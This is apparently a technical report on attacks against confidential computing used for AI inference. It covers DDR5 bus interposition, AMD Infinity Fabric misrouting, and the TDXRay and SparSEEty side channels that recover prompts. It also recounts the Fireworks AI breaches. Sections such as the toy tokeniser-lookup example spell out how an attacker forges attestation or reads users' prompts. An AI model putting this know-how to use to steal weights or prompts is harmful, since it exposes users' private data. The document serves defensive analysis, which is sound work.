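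### From WireTap to TEE.fail

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and used the repeated ciphertexts to extract an SGX attestation key from a machine with "fully trusted status", according to SecurityWeek.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham designed Battering RAM, which interferes with memory instead of only observing it. It makes a protected address and an unprotected address point to the same memory location, so an attacker can read and change the protected data through the unprotected address. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros.

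According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. Newer servers use DDR5, which runs faster and is harder to observe. WireTap's designers had suggested higher memory speeds as a defence, but TEE.fail, which most of the same group developed, showed that DDR5 was not fast enough to prevent such attacks. Intel says the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

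Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system, which someone attacking their own server already has.

| Target | What the researchers obtained | What it allows |
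|---|---|---|
| Intel fifth-generation Xeon with current patches | The key that certifies the machine's attestation keys | Forging any SGX or TDX report |
| AMD Zen 5 | A program's signing keys from inside a CVM | Impersonating that program |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | A genuine report from another computer, without breaking the GPU | Passing NVIDIA's checks with an unprotected workload |
| Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX | The network's master key | Reading the network's confidential data |

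The Intel result is the most serious. SGX and TDX both rely on a single Intel-signed enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues recovered that enclave's key by observing one signing operation, then used it to certify attestation keys they had made. The machine they attacked had all of Intel's updates, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it.

On AMD, Chuang and colleagues stole keys belonging to a cryptographic program inside a CVM, but they did not demonstrate the theft of AMD's attestation key. This result is narrower than some press coverage suggests. The Hacker News (2025), for example, reported that the attack extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attack worked even though the processor had Ciphertext Hiding, a newer protection that prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not cover the wiring outside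 the chip. The result still matters for AI services because many of them keep the private keys for their users' connections inside a CVM.

#### Passing NVIDIA's checks without a TEE

A verifier that checks the reports of a CVM and its GPU also relies on the software in the CVM to confirm that the two are connected. If the CVM's report is forged, the verifier has no trustworthy evidence of that connection.

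Chuang and colleagues tested this with dstack, the software that Yang and colleagues later extended to run many pods in one CVM. They forged the TDX report and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one hosting programming notebooks and one giving users access to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

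A customer of such a service would see valid evidence from two chip manufacturers while the operator read every prompt. The attack does not show that anyone can read data inside a GPU that is really in confidential mode. But customers cannot benefit from that mode if they can't tell whether their prompts go to a GPU that uses it.

### How Fabricked misleads AMD's security processor

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips. An interconnect called Infinity Fabric carries memory requests between them and connects them to a separate security processor, which sets up the protection for CVMs and signs attestation reports.

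When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor fills in a table with access rules for each page of memory. The hardware uses this table to block the host from changing pages that belong to a CVM. The table also has to protect the pages where it is stored, or the host could rewrite it.

The motherboard's firmware controls some of the interconnect's routing rules. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted because the cloud company or the board's manufacturer supplies it. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's *FABRICKED* describes two flaws in how AMD's chips guarded against untrusted firmware. The security processor did not check that the firmware had locked the routing rules. The interconnect also applied rules intended for devices to the security processor's writes to ordinary memory.

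A malicious host can therefore divert these writes away from the table. Suppose page 7 contains the table. The security processor sends a rule closing page 7 to the host, but the interconnect discards it. The setup finishes without an error, but the table still lists page 7 as open, so the host can change the rules for every other page.

Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated two uses of this flaw. In one, which worked every time, the host started altered software and replaced its stored measurement with that of an approved version. In the toy example, the host would replace 88 with 81, and the security processor would then sign 81 with its genuine key.

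In the other, a CVM passed attestation legitimately, and the host then switched on its debug mode, which lets the host read and alter all of the CVM's memory. The debug setting is encrypted, so the host could only scramble it, with a 50% chance of success on each try. Over 1,006 experiments, the host needed 1.97 tries on average and took about 1.6 milliseconds. The CVM does not detect the failed tries or the successful one.

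Fabricked and TEE.fail suit different attackers. Fabricked does not extract a key, so the attacker can forge reports only on an AMD machine they control, and they also need to replace the motherboard's firmware. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor may not be able to do that, because some boards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A cloud company that designs its own boards would not face that barrier, and it is one of the parties that SEV-SNP is supposed to exclude.

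#### AMD's fix

Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor on one motherboard. They did not try the attack on a cloud provider's machines, partly because a mistake could have left a rented server unable to start. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) refers to "some Zen 5-based products", but lists fixes for four series of EPYC server processors, going back to Zen 3.

AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025, released the main firmware fixes between 26 November and 15 December, and published its notice on 14 April 2026. It rated the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, judging that it could seriously harm a CVM's integrity but not affect its confidentiality. That rating seems too low, since a host that turns on debug mode can read the CVM's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe the flaw as a threat to both integrity and confidentiality.

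Installing the fix on honest servers does not stop an attacker from leaving old firmware on their own server, as in the "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack on a KMS. AMD therefore published the minimum version numbers that a verifier should require in an attestation report.

### More flaws in a single year

Fabricked was one of several flaws in CVM hardware and firmware that became public in the first half of 2026:

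| Flaw | Processors | What a malicious host could do | First fixes | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | AMD | Corrupt a program running in a CVM | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| TDX migration flaw | Intel | Turn on debug mode while a CVM moves between machines | September to December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Fabricked | AMD | Forge attestation, or turn on debug mode | November 2025 | April 2026 |
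| BREAKFAST | AMD | Forge attestation, or turn on debug mode | November 2025 | May 2026 |

BREAKFAST also exploits Infinity Fabric. The security processor has the highest privileges on the chip and carries out certain memory operations for the host. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found in *BREAKFAST* that a host could redirect one of these operations from ordinary memory to the chip's internal settings. The security processor then switched off part of the protection it was meant to enforce. On Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the attack worked every time and took 1 to 25 milliseconds once that protection was off.

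Giersfeld and colleagues see the two attacks as part of a wider class, because both arise from letting the untrusted host influence how the interconnect routes requests. They proposed fixes for the specific causes and called for deeper design changes. The same research group found both flaws within about two months, so more flaws of this kind would not be surprising.

AMD split BREAKFAST into two vulnerabilities and gave the worse one a score of 8.5. The BREAKFAST fix is harder to verify from outside than the Fabricked fix. In September 2026, AMD (2026) removed the attestation version numbers from its notice, so verifiers no longer have a published value to require. Both fixes arrived in the same main firmware packages, but AMD does not say that the version number for one proves that the other is present.

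StackWarp corrupts the software in a CVM after a genuine attestation check, rather than forging the attestation. Many processors run two threads on each core, and Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found an undocumented setting that one thread could use to disturb the other. A host on one thread could change where a CVM's program looked for its working data. In four demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues recovered a private key, bypassed a password check and twice gained administrator privileges.

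They concluded that StackWarp fully breaks SEV-SNP's integrity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scoring system. The four demonstrations make it hard to use AMD's scores as a guide to the damage an attacker could do.

#### Google's review of Intel TDX

Google and Intel found the Intel flaw during a planned review of a newer version of TDX in mid-2025. The review was mainly meant to test live migration, which moves a running CVM to another machine. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek, the review also identified 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

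The worst vulnerability, with a score of 7.9, let the receiving host take over a CVM during a move. Intel's software checked that debug mode was off when the CVM's settings arrived, but not again when the transfer finished. The host could change the settings in between and then read the CVM's private data. The CVM had already passed attestation on its original machine, so its owner might have sent it secrets before the move.

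The flaw affected only CVMs whose owners allowed migration, a choice that appears in the attestation report. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The review also illustrates the drawback of a larger trusted computing base. Migration and another new feature had added 34,862 lines to the software that TDX users have to trust.

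#### How often the patches come

Google Cloud published eight security bulletins about its CVMs between February 2024 and August 2026, four of them in 2026. It had already applied fixes in seven cases. The August 2026 bulletin covered several TDX flaws that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory.

The rising number of bulletins means that customers should expect new flaws several times a year and need a way to raise the minimum versions that their verifiers accept. The increase does not prove that the hardware is getting worse, since more researchers are studying it and the products are gaining features.

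Customers also could not act for more than three months after AMD learned of Fabricked, because even a fully patched machine was vulnerable. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies have to learn about a flaw before their customers do in order to install the fix, even though in confidential computing the cloud company may be the attacker.

### Should a TEE resist physical attacks?

Intel and AMD treat software attacks differently from physical ones. AMD fixed Fabricked because SEV-SNP's stated threat model includes a malicious host. AMD does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside that model, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

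Intel takes the same position. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, and it said that TEE.fail did not change its view. It referred to its 2021 paper, which described the limits of its server memory encryption against someone with physical access. Intel thinks customers need to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

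Chuang and colleagues accept that the manufacturers stated this limit, but object that people deploy TEEs as if it did not exist. Server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain projects let anyone join with a server at home, as long as it passes attestation. Operators of such systems have often dismissed physical attacks as requiring a laboratory and expensive equipment.

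Confidential computing is often described as preventing the cloud provider from seeing customers' data. But the provider has physical access to the servers, and the manufacturers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, so the accurate claim is that the provider's software cannot see the data. The manufacturers did disclose this limit, and most customers of a large cloud company probably worry more about hacked software than about a technician tampering with the hardware.

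The manufacturers' advice is also incomplete, because an attacker can extract a key from a server elsewhere and use it to impersonate a machine at the well-guarded provider a customer has chosen. Guards help only if the verifier also knows which machines they protect.

### Four kinds of remedy

The available defences work against different parts of the two attacks:

| Remedy | Against TEE.fail | Against Fabricked |
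|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates | Cannot repair the memory encryption | Repair the flaw, if verifiers also reject old versions |
| Lists of known machines | Exclude keys from other servers, but not a key stolen from a listed one | Exclude an attacker's own server, but not a listed server with a malicious operator |
| Guarded buildings | Keep outsiders away from the memory wiring | Offer little protection, because the attack uses software |
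| Stronger memory encryption | Removes the repeated ciphertexts, but requires new processors | Might block both demonstrations if it also detected altered and replayed memory |

Firmware updates are the easiest remedy, and they work well against firmware bugs. But they can't fix the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption on its current processors, and the researchers expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

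A list of known machines is the most useful immediate defence against a stolen key. If a KMS releases weights only to 200 listed processors, a key from a second-hand server is useless because its certificate belongs to an unlisted processor. The attacker has to reach one of the 200. Apple's hardware ledger for Google's data centres and Meta's log of trusted processors both follow this approach. Intel says owners can use the certificates in its attestation system to show which machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are building similar checks.

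The drawback is that someone has to compile the list and keep it accurate. Attestation was supposed to let a customer trust the hardware without trusting whoever runs it, but relying on the operator's list means trusting the operator again. A model owner who buys and inspects the servers can make a reliable list, while a chatbot user has to accept the provider's.

Guarded buildings make the list more meaningful because they keep outsiders away from the servers. They can also make it difficult for a single employee to attach equipment unnoticed, for instance if two people must be present when anyone opens a server. They don't protect against a provider that chooses to attack its customers or obeys a government order to do so. Some projects now ask for proof that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre. This shifts trust to the cloud company, which may be acceptable if the main worry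 is an unknown person with a server at home.

Better memory encryption would deal with the cause of TEE.fail, but Chuang and colleagues say that achieving it at the scale of server memory needs more research. Intel recommends a mode on its newer processors that adds integrity checks, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM but do not stop TEE.fail's passive observation. WireTap suggests changing software so that sensitive values never repeat in memory, but developers would have to do this for every program that handles a secret.

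A sensible policy for a company running a valuable model on rented servers combines a list of specific processors, a recognised data centre and up-to-date minimum firmware versions. The provider's own technicians could still attack a listed machine. Stronger encryption would make that harder, but it would not hide which parts of memory a program uses, and that pattern can reveal a prompt even if nobody breaks the encryption.

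## TDXRay: recovering prompts from encrypted virtual machines

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) showed that a malicious host can recover users' prompts by watching which parts of memory a CVM uses. The attack works against a genuine CVM whose encryption and attestation are both intact, whereas TEE.fail and Fabricked make an unprotected machine look protected.

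### What the host can see without reading memory

A host cannot read a CVM's memory, but it still manages that memory, and it shares the processor's hardware with the CVM.

Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4 KB. TDX lets the host block a page temporarily, for example while moving a CVM to another machine. If the CVM tries to access a blocked page, the CVM pauses and the host can identify the page. A malicious host can block a group of pages, record the first one the CVM tries to access, unblock only that page and let the CVM continue. By repeating this, the host gets an ordered list of the pages the CVM uses.

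The host can also use timing to tell which 64-byte block within a page the CVM has used recently. The processor keeps recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, in blocks of this size. If the host tries to read one of the CVM's addresses, it gets only a fixed pattern, but the time this takes depends on whether the CVM has used that address recently.

This information is harmless if a program uses the same memory whatever its input. This is true of most of a language model's arithmetic, since the model normally multiplies by the same weights for every prompt, but the memory used in tokenisation depends on the prompt.

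### A five-word prompt

A program called a tokeniser splits each prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. Searching the whole table would be slow, so a fixed rule assigns each token to a short list, which the tokeniser searches until it finds a match.

In a toy version, every word is a token and the rule is to count its letters. The numbers in brackets are places in memory.

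| List | Entries, in the order the tokeniser checks them |
|---|---|
| Two letters | is (17), my (52) |
| Four letters | came (8), test (31), back (64) |
| Eight letters | negative (23), positive (45) |

Suppose a user types "my test came back positive":

| Word | Places the tokeniser reads |
|---|---|
| my | 17, 52 |
| test | 8, 31 |
| came | 8 |
| back | 8, 31, 64 |
| positive | 23, 45 |

The host sees only which places in memory the tokeniser visits, and in what order. Between words, the tokeniser returns to another part of memory, so the host can tell where each lookup ends. The last place in each lookup holds the matching word, so the host reads the prompt by finding places 52, 31, 8, 64 and 45 in its own copy of the table. If the prompt had said the test came back negative, the last lookup would have ended at 23.

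The vocabulary and the rule are usually public, but the host has to locate each entry in the CVM's memory, which it can do by sending its own prompts. If it sends "test" ten times and then twenty times, visits to the page containing "test" will roughly double. Llama 3.2, one of the models in the study, has 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages, and finding one token on each page reveals the positions of the rest. The search took about six hours, and its results remained valid until the program restarted.

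Real tokenisers also look up fragments that they later discard, so the recovered text mixes the prompt with many of these fragments. Hornetz and colleagues used another language model to pick out the prompt.

### How much of the text came back

The attacker in the study controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, as a cloud administrator or an intruder on the host might. The attacker has no physical access to the server and needs neither help from software inside the CVM nor the model's weights.

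Hornetz and colleagues tested the side channels on three Intel processors: the Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P. They ran the prompt attack on the 6736P, the newest of the three, using the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The CVM processed each of 500 one-sentence questions once. A separate test used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
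|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles revealing full payment card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles revealing the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

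similarity = 1 − changes ÷ length of the longer text

A recovered prompt can score high and still get an important word wrong. If the host recovered "my test came back negative" instead of "my test came back positive", only four of the 26 characters would be wrong, and the score would be 85%. The share of perfect recoveries, 57% for Llama and 63% for Gemma, is therefore a useful second measure.

Users would probably not notice the attack. Tokenising a question under observation took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

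The attack targeted a test program in a CVM with a single processor core. A commercial service handles many prompts at once, so overlapping lookups could be harder to separate. A secret vocabulary would block the attack as described, but Hornetz and colleagues consider secret vocabularies rare because companies often adapt public models and keep the original vocabulary.

A confidential GPU does not prevent the leak. The models in these tests ran entirely on the CPU, but tokenisation usually happens there even when a GPU runs the model, so the host sees the lookups before the GPU receives the tokens. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU is not practical, because tokenisation involves many small decisions, which GPUs handle badly. When Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OTRO*, tokenisation took 632 times as long.

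### Intel's response

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. The researchers acknowledge on their project page that TDX's threat model already excluded side channels of this kind.

Intel responded publicly in April. In *TDXRay* (2026), the company describes the attack as relying on "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware and says that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines.

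This is technically correct, but it leaves a lot of work to developers. Standard tokenisers do not hide their lookups, so a customer who moves an ordinary model server into a CVM would be exposed without making any unusual mistake.

Google helped produce the TDXRay research, and several of the researchers work there. In May 2026, Google cited TDXRay in a post about the side channels that researchers regularly find in TEEs, according to sysdesign-wiki's *TDXray (side-channel research)*. Apple's policy of verifying the host's software as well as the CVM could help against this attack, because TDXRay runs as an extra module in the host's operating system.

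The study did not test AMD processors, and its techniques are specific to Intel. But hosts can also track which pages a CVM uses under AMD's SEV-SNP, so a similar attack may be possible. WhatsApp's auditors had warned Meta that tokenisation on its AMD machines carried this risk.

### Making every lookup look the same

The most direct defence is to make the tokeniser's memory accesses independent of the prompt. In the toy example, the tokeniser could read all seven places for every word, so all five-word prompts would look alike. But reading 128,256 entries for every token would be too slow.

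Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the pattern with fewer reads by storing the entries in a secret order that changes over time. Hornetz and colleagues built a lookup table this way. They considered the delay acceptable for short prompts because lookups took 53 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds each. Lee and colleagues tested a similar design in a full model server and considered it impractical. It tripled the average wait for the first token and made the wait five times as long in the worst case.

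OTRO, the design Lee and colleagues proposed in June 2026, uses a simpler form of ORAM. The tokeniser reads each position in the shuffled table at most once, then keeps the entry in a small store that it scans in full at every lookup. If a word repeats, the tokeniser takes its entry from the store and reads an unused dummy entry from the table. The host therefore sees reads at two new, random-looking positions for both "test test" and "test positive".

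After a set number of lookups, the program has to reshuffle the table, which is slow. But the entries in a tokeniser's table never change, so OTRO can keep several copies in different orders and use one while it reshuffles the others. It also splits long prompts into parts, so the GPU can start on one part while the CPU tokenises the next.

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a TDX virtual machine with an H100:

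- **Long prompts.** At 100,000 words, three of the four models produced their first token 2 to 4% sooner than with an ordinary tokeniser, because the overlap with the GPU's work hid the extra cost.
- **Shorter prompts.** At 2,000 words, the wait for those three models was about twice as long. The delay was still small, since the first token took only about 260 milliseconds.
- **A small, fast model.** Gemma-3-4B read prompts too quickly for the copies to reshuffle in time. Its wait was 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on prompts of more than 16,000 words.
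- **Memory.** The copies needed 1.2 to 2.4 GB, a small amount on a server that runs large models.

OTRO does not hide a prompt's length. Lee and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker who already has a list of 20,000 possible prompts. Length alone narrowed the list to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely candidates. Knowing the exact number of lookups as well would have left about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to round the number up. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, length alone left about two candidates. A real attacker rarely has such a list, but might when users choose from standard questions.

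### Detecting the attack or changing the hardware

A program inside the CVM could watch for the attack, since blocking pages causes an unusual number of interruptions and cache misses. TDX lets software in the CVM count these events. Detection would add less overhead than ORAM, but the host may already have part of a prompt by the time the program detects the attack. The program would also have to distinguish an attack from a busy server. Hornetz and colleagues did not test this defence. It might work best while the attacker is locating the tokens, a step that slowed the model about tenfold in their tests.

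Changes to the cache could stop the timing measurements. When the host tries to read a CVM's address, current Intel processors may have to remove the CVM's data from the cache, which takes a measurable amount of time. A new design could let the cache hold entries for both the host and the CVM, or make every attempt by the host take as long as if the data were not in the cache. The host could still follow the CVM page by page, so Hornetz and colleagues also want CVM owners to be able to stop the host from blocking pages. Many CVMs never move between machines and so do not need page blocking. Customers would have to wait for Intel to make these changes, and the cache redesign would require new processors.

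### SparSEEty: leaks from skipped work

Protecting the tokeniser is not enough if the model itself uses different memory for different prompts. This can happen in models where most neurons, which are small units of calculation, produce zero for any given token. Serving software can save time by skipping the weights that would only multiply those zeros.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, August 2026) showed that which weights a model skips reveals the text. Suppose "positive" activates neurons 1 and 3, while "negative" activates 2 and 3. If the host sees the model use the weights for neurons 1 and 3, it can rule out "negative". In most of the tested models, each neuron's weights fill 8 KB, or two pages, so the host can track which weights are used by blocking pages, without monitoring the cache.

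The attacker also runs a copy of the model to rank the likely next words, then accepts the first one that fits the observed pattern. This requires the weights of the model or of the public model it is based on, but the attacker does not need to send the service any prompts. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore also makes its users' prompts harder to recover.

Jo and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, running on the CPU in a real TDX virtual machine. An attacker who watched 100 neurons could recover both prompts and answers with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlap between texts from 0 to 1. The attack slowed the service by only 3.7 to 7.2%, so an alarm based on slow responses could miss it. When the attacker watched fewer neurons, some errors looked plausible, such as the year 2001 instead of 1984 in one recovered prompt.

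The study did not test a GPU in confidential mode. Running the whole model on a GPU would hide these accesses from the host, but some services leave part of the work to the CPU. Jo and colleagues estimated what an attacker could learn if the CPU handled only the less active half of the neurons. The attacker would still get perfect scores on three of the models but almost nothing from one. Operators can also turn off the skipping, but this could cut the model's speed by up to half.

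### Neighbours on the same server

Two studies from late 2026 consider a weaker attacker, a customer who rents part of the same server but has no control over the host, and neither study's attack recovers text.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. Operators can divide its GPU into partitions for different customers. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, and software moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All partitions share the counters and this software, so one customer's activity can delay another's.

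By timing such delays, the attacker could identify with about 94% accuracy which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. In a small test with one model, the attacker estimated the combined length of prompt and answer to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse. The experiments used containers that shared one GPU driver, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues do not report a test of confidential mode.

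Customers with separate GPUs can still share a server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's reads from that memory. The reads slowed down when another GPU was writing to many different pages there, and the slowdown revealed how long the model on that other GPU took to answer.

The attacker could estimate answer lengths very accurately when it could tell separate requests apart, but this worked in only six of nine runs on the larger models. It could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. This did not work on Mistral-7B because it rarely refused the test prompts.

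The attack needs a model that keeps writing to main memory while it generates an answer, as some models do when they are too large for the GPU. A standard vLLM server, which wrote in short bursts, did not leak. Song and colleagues tested ordinary processes, containers and user accounts. They found no signal when data passed through a bounce buffer. NVIDIA's confidential mode on Hopper also uses a bounce buffer, but they did not test confidential mode.

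The host of a confidential service can often already see the timing and size of requests, as Cohere acknowledges for Model Vault. These attacks could give some of the same information to an ordinary customer. Operators can make the attacks harder by placing customers who do not trust each other on separate memory controllers, the circuits that handle access to main memory. In Song and colleagues' test, this reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3.

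## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI runs and adapts open-weight models, which anyone can download, for more than 10,000 business customers. In October 2026, intruders broke into its systems twice and took customers' data. Fireworks has described stolen credentials and a break-in at one of its suppliers, but no attack on a processor or encrypted memory.

### Two incidents in three weeks

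On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables belonging to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored passwords for other services in these variables, including API keys and access tokens. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic. By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how the intruder got the credentials.

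On 23 October, attackers hit an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used that company to reach the machines and ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", in the words of Fireworks' updated bulletin of 9 November (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day and says it has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

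Fireworks connects the attacks to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

### What the intruders took

According to the updated bulletin, the intruders reached billing addresses, invoices, account balances, and the names and descriptions of customers' resources. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers. For a limited number of accounts, the intruders also reached secrets, datasets, and incomplete model weights.

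Reports differ on which breach exposed the datasets and weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes the exposure to the first, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes it to the second. Claims Journal also cites an unnamed person who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

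"Incomplete" could mean that the intruders copied only some of a model's files, or that they copied a model whose training had not finished. Either could still be valuable. If a customer had adapted a public model and the intruders got 60 of its 80 layers, they could try taking the missing 20 from the public model. The result would probably be worse than the customer's model, but it might keep some of the improvements the customer had paid for.

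### Notion's chats

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models in its product. It also used Fireworks to classify users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reports the theft of a small dataset, which turns out to contain synthetic test data |
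| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set of stolen data |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers |

The stolen data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most had no label identifying their author or workspace, and they did not include the results of tools the AI used. The missing labels protect users only if the chat itself does not identify them. A user might have pasted in a contract or a password, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had entered.

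KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion says on its help page that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks says its inference service keeps no data by default and was not affected by the breach. Both companies' statements could be true if Notion's classification work ran as batch jobs, which process uploaded files instead of live requests, but neither company has confirmed this.

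The stolen data also included material that customers in Notion's early access programme had volunteered for training experiments, according to KIberblick.

### Keys that open a customer's own systems

Two other companies had given Fireworks credentials for storage they controlled. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks that held driver's licence data. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials, an intruder used valid credentials to read that data. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. Lilly (2026) reports in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* that the theft exposed licence records and personal details of more than 149,000 people.

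Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing records of coding sessions. The key gave read-only access, but some records contained other credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used these to reach Cursor's support tools and archived source code. On 29 October, the intruder used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in the 11 hours before Cursor removed it, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

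Uber, Cursor and Notion trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David points out that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

### Where the stolen data was

Fireworks' bulletins give few technical details, so the locations and protections in this table are partly an analysis of what the companies have said.

| What the intruders took | Where it was | In a running inference service? | Protection most likely to help |
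|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' keys and tokens | Settings of evaluation jobs | No | Attestation-gated key release |
| Billing and account records | Probably billing and account systems | No | Separate identities with few privileges |
| Datasets | Not disclosed, perhaps storage or development machines | Probably not | Encrypted storage with keys outside Fireworks' control |
| Incomplete weights | Not disclosed | Probably not | The same |
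| Notion's chats | Data that Fireworks had kept | Unclear | Software that provably keeps nothing |
| Uber's licence records | Uber's cloud storage | No | Limits on where the credentials work |
| Cursor's coding records | Cursor's cloud storage | No | The same, and removing credentials from the records |

Fireworks found no impact on its inference service or on its Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). If that is right, running only the inference service in TEEs would have prevented little or none of the known theft.

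### What attestation could have blocked

If the evaluation jobs had run in TEEs, attestation-gated key release would probably have protected their secrets. Each customer could have stored its tokens encrypted and released the key only to an evaluation program it had approved. An intruder reading a job's settings would then have found the tokens only in encrypted form.

This works only if the customer controls the key service. Otherwise the intruder might have edited the release policy, as in the cloud-account attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

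The same method could protect datasets and weights in storage, but it is harder to use on development machines. The unauthorised workload of 24 October would have failed attestation because nobody had approved it. But developers write and run new programs all day, and a policy strict enough to stop the intruder would hinder them too. They might loosen the policy or work with unencrypted copies. Keeping customers' data off these machines is simpler. The theft of the synthetic test data in the first set of stolen Notion files, for example, exposed no customers.

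Whether CVMs would have helped in the second incident depends on how the intruder got from the cloud company to Fireworks' machines. A CVM could have kept an intruder who controlled the hypervisor from reading its memory, but not one who had a working login to the machine. Fireworks has not said which kind of access the intruder had.

If Fireworks had run the classification program in a TEE and published the program's code, Notion could have used attestation before sending any chats to confirm that the program kept nothing, instead of relying on a promise. Apple's PCC uses this approach for its users' requests. Attestation would not have covered the training experiments, which need stored data.

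Billing records are different because staff and other programs have to read them routinely. An intruder with a valid login can read the same records from a database in a TEE as from an ordinary database.

### Separate identities and narrower network paths

Separate service identities could have reduced the number of customers affected by the first incident. Suppose 500 customers run evaluation jobs. If one internal credential can read the settings of every job, a thief who steals it gets all 500 customers' secrets. If each job has its own identity, a stolen credential exposes only one customer. Fireworks has not published how many jobs its stolen credentials could reach, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

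Services with separate identities also need narrow permissions. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an attack on another organisation in which an intruder stole a token from one application's pod. The token allowed the intruder to create a privileged pod and use it to collect the tokens of every service on the same node. One of those tokens led to full control of the cluster. The separation between services in C8s would limit such an attack only if no ordinary service could start privileged programs.

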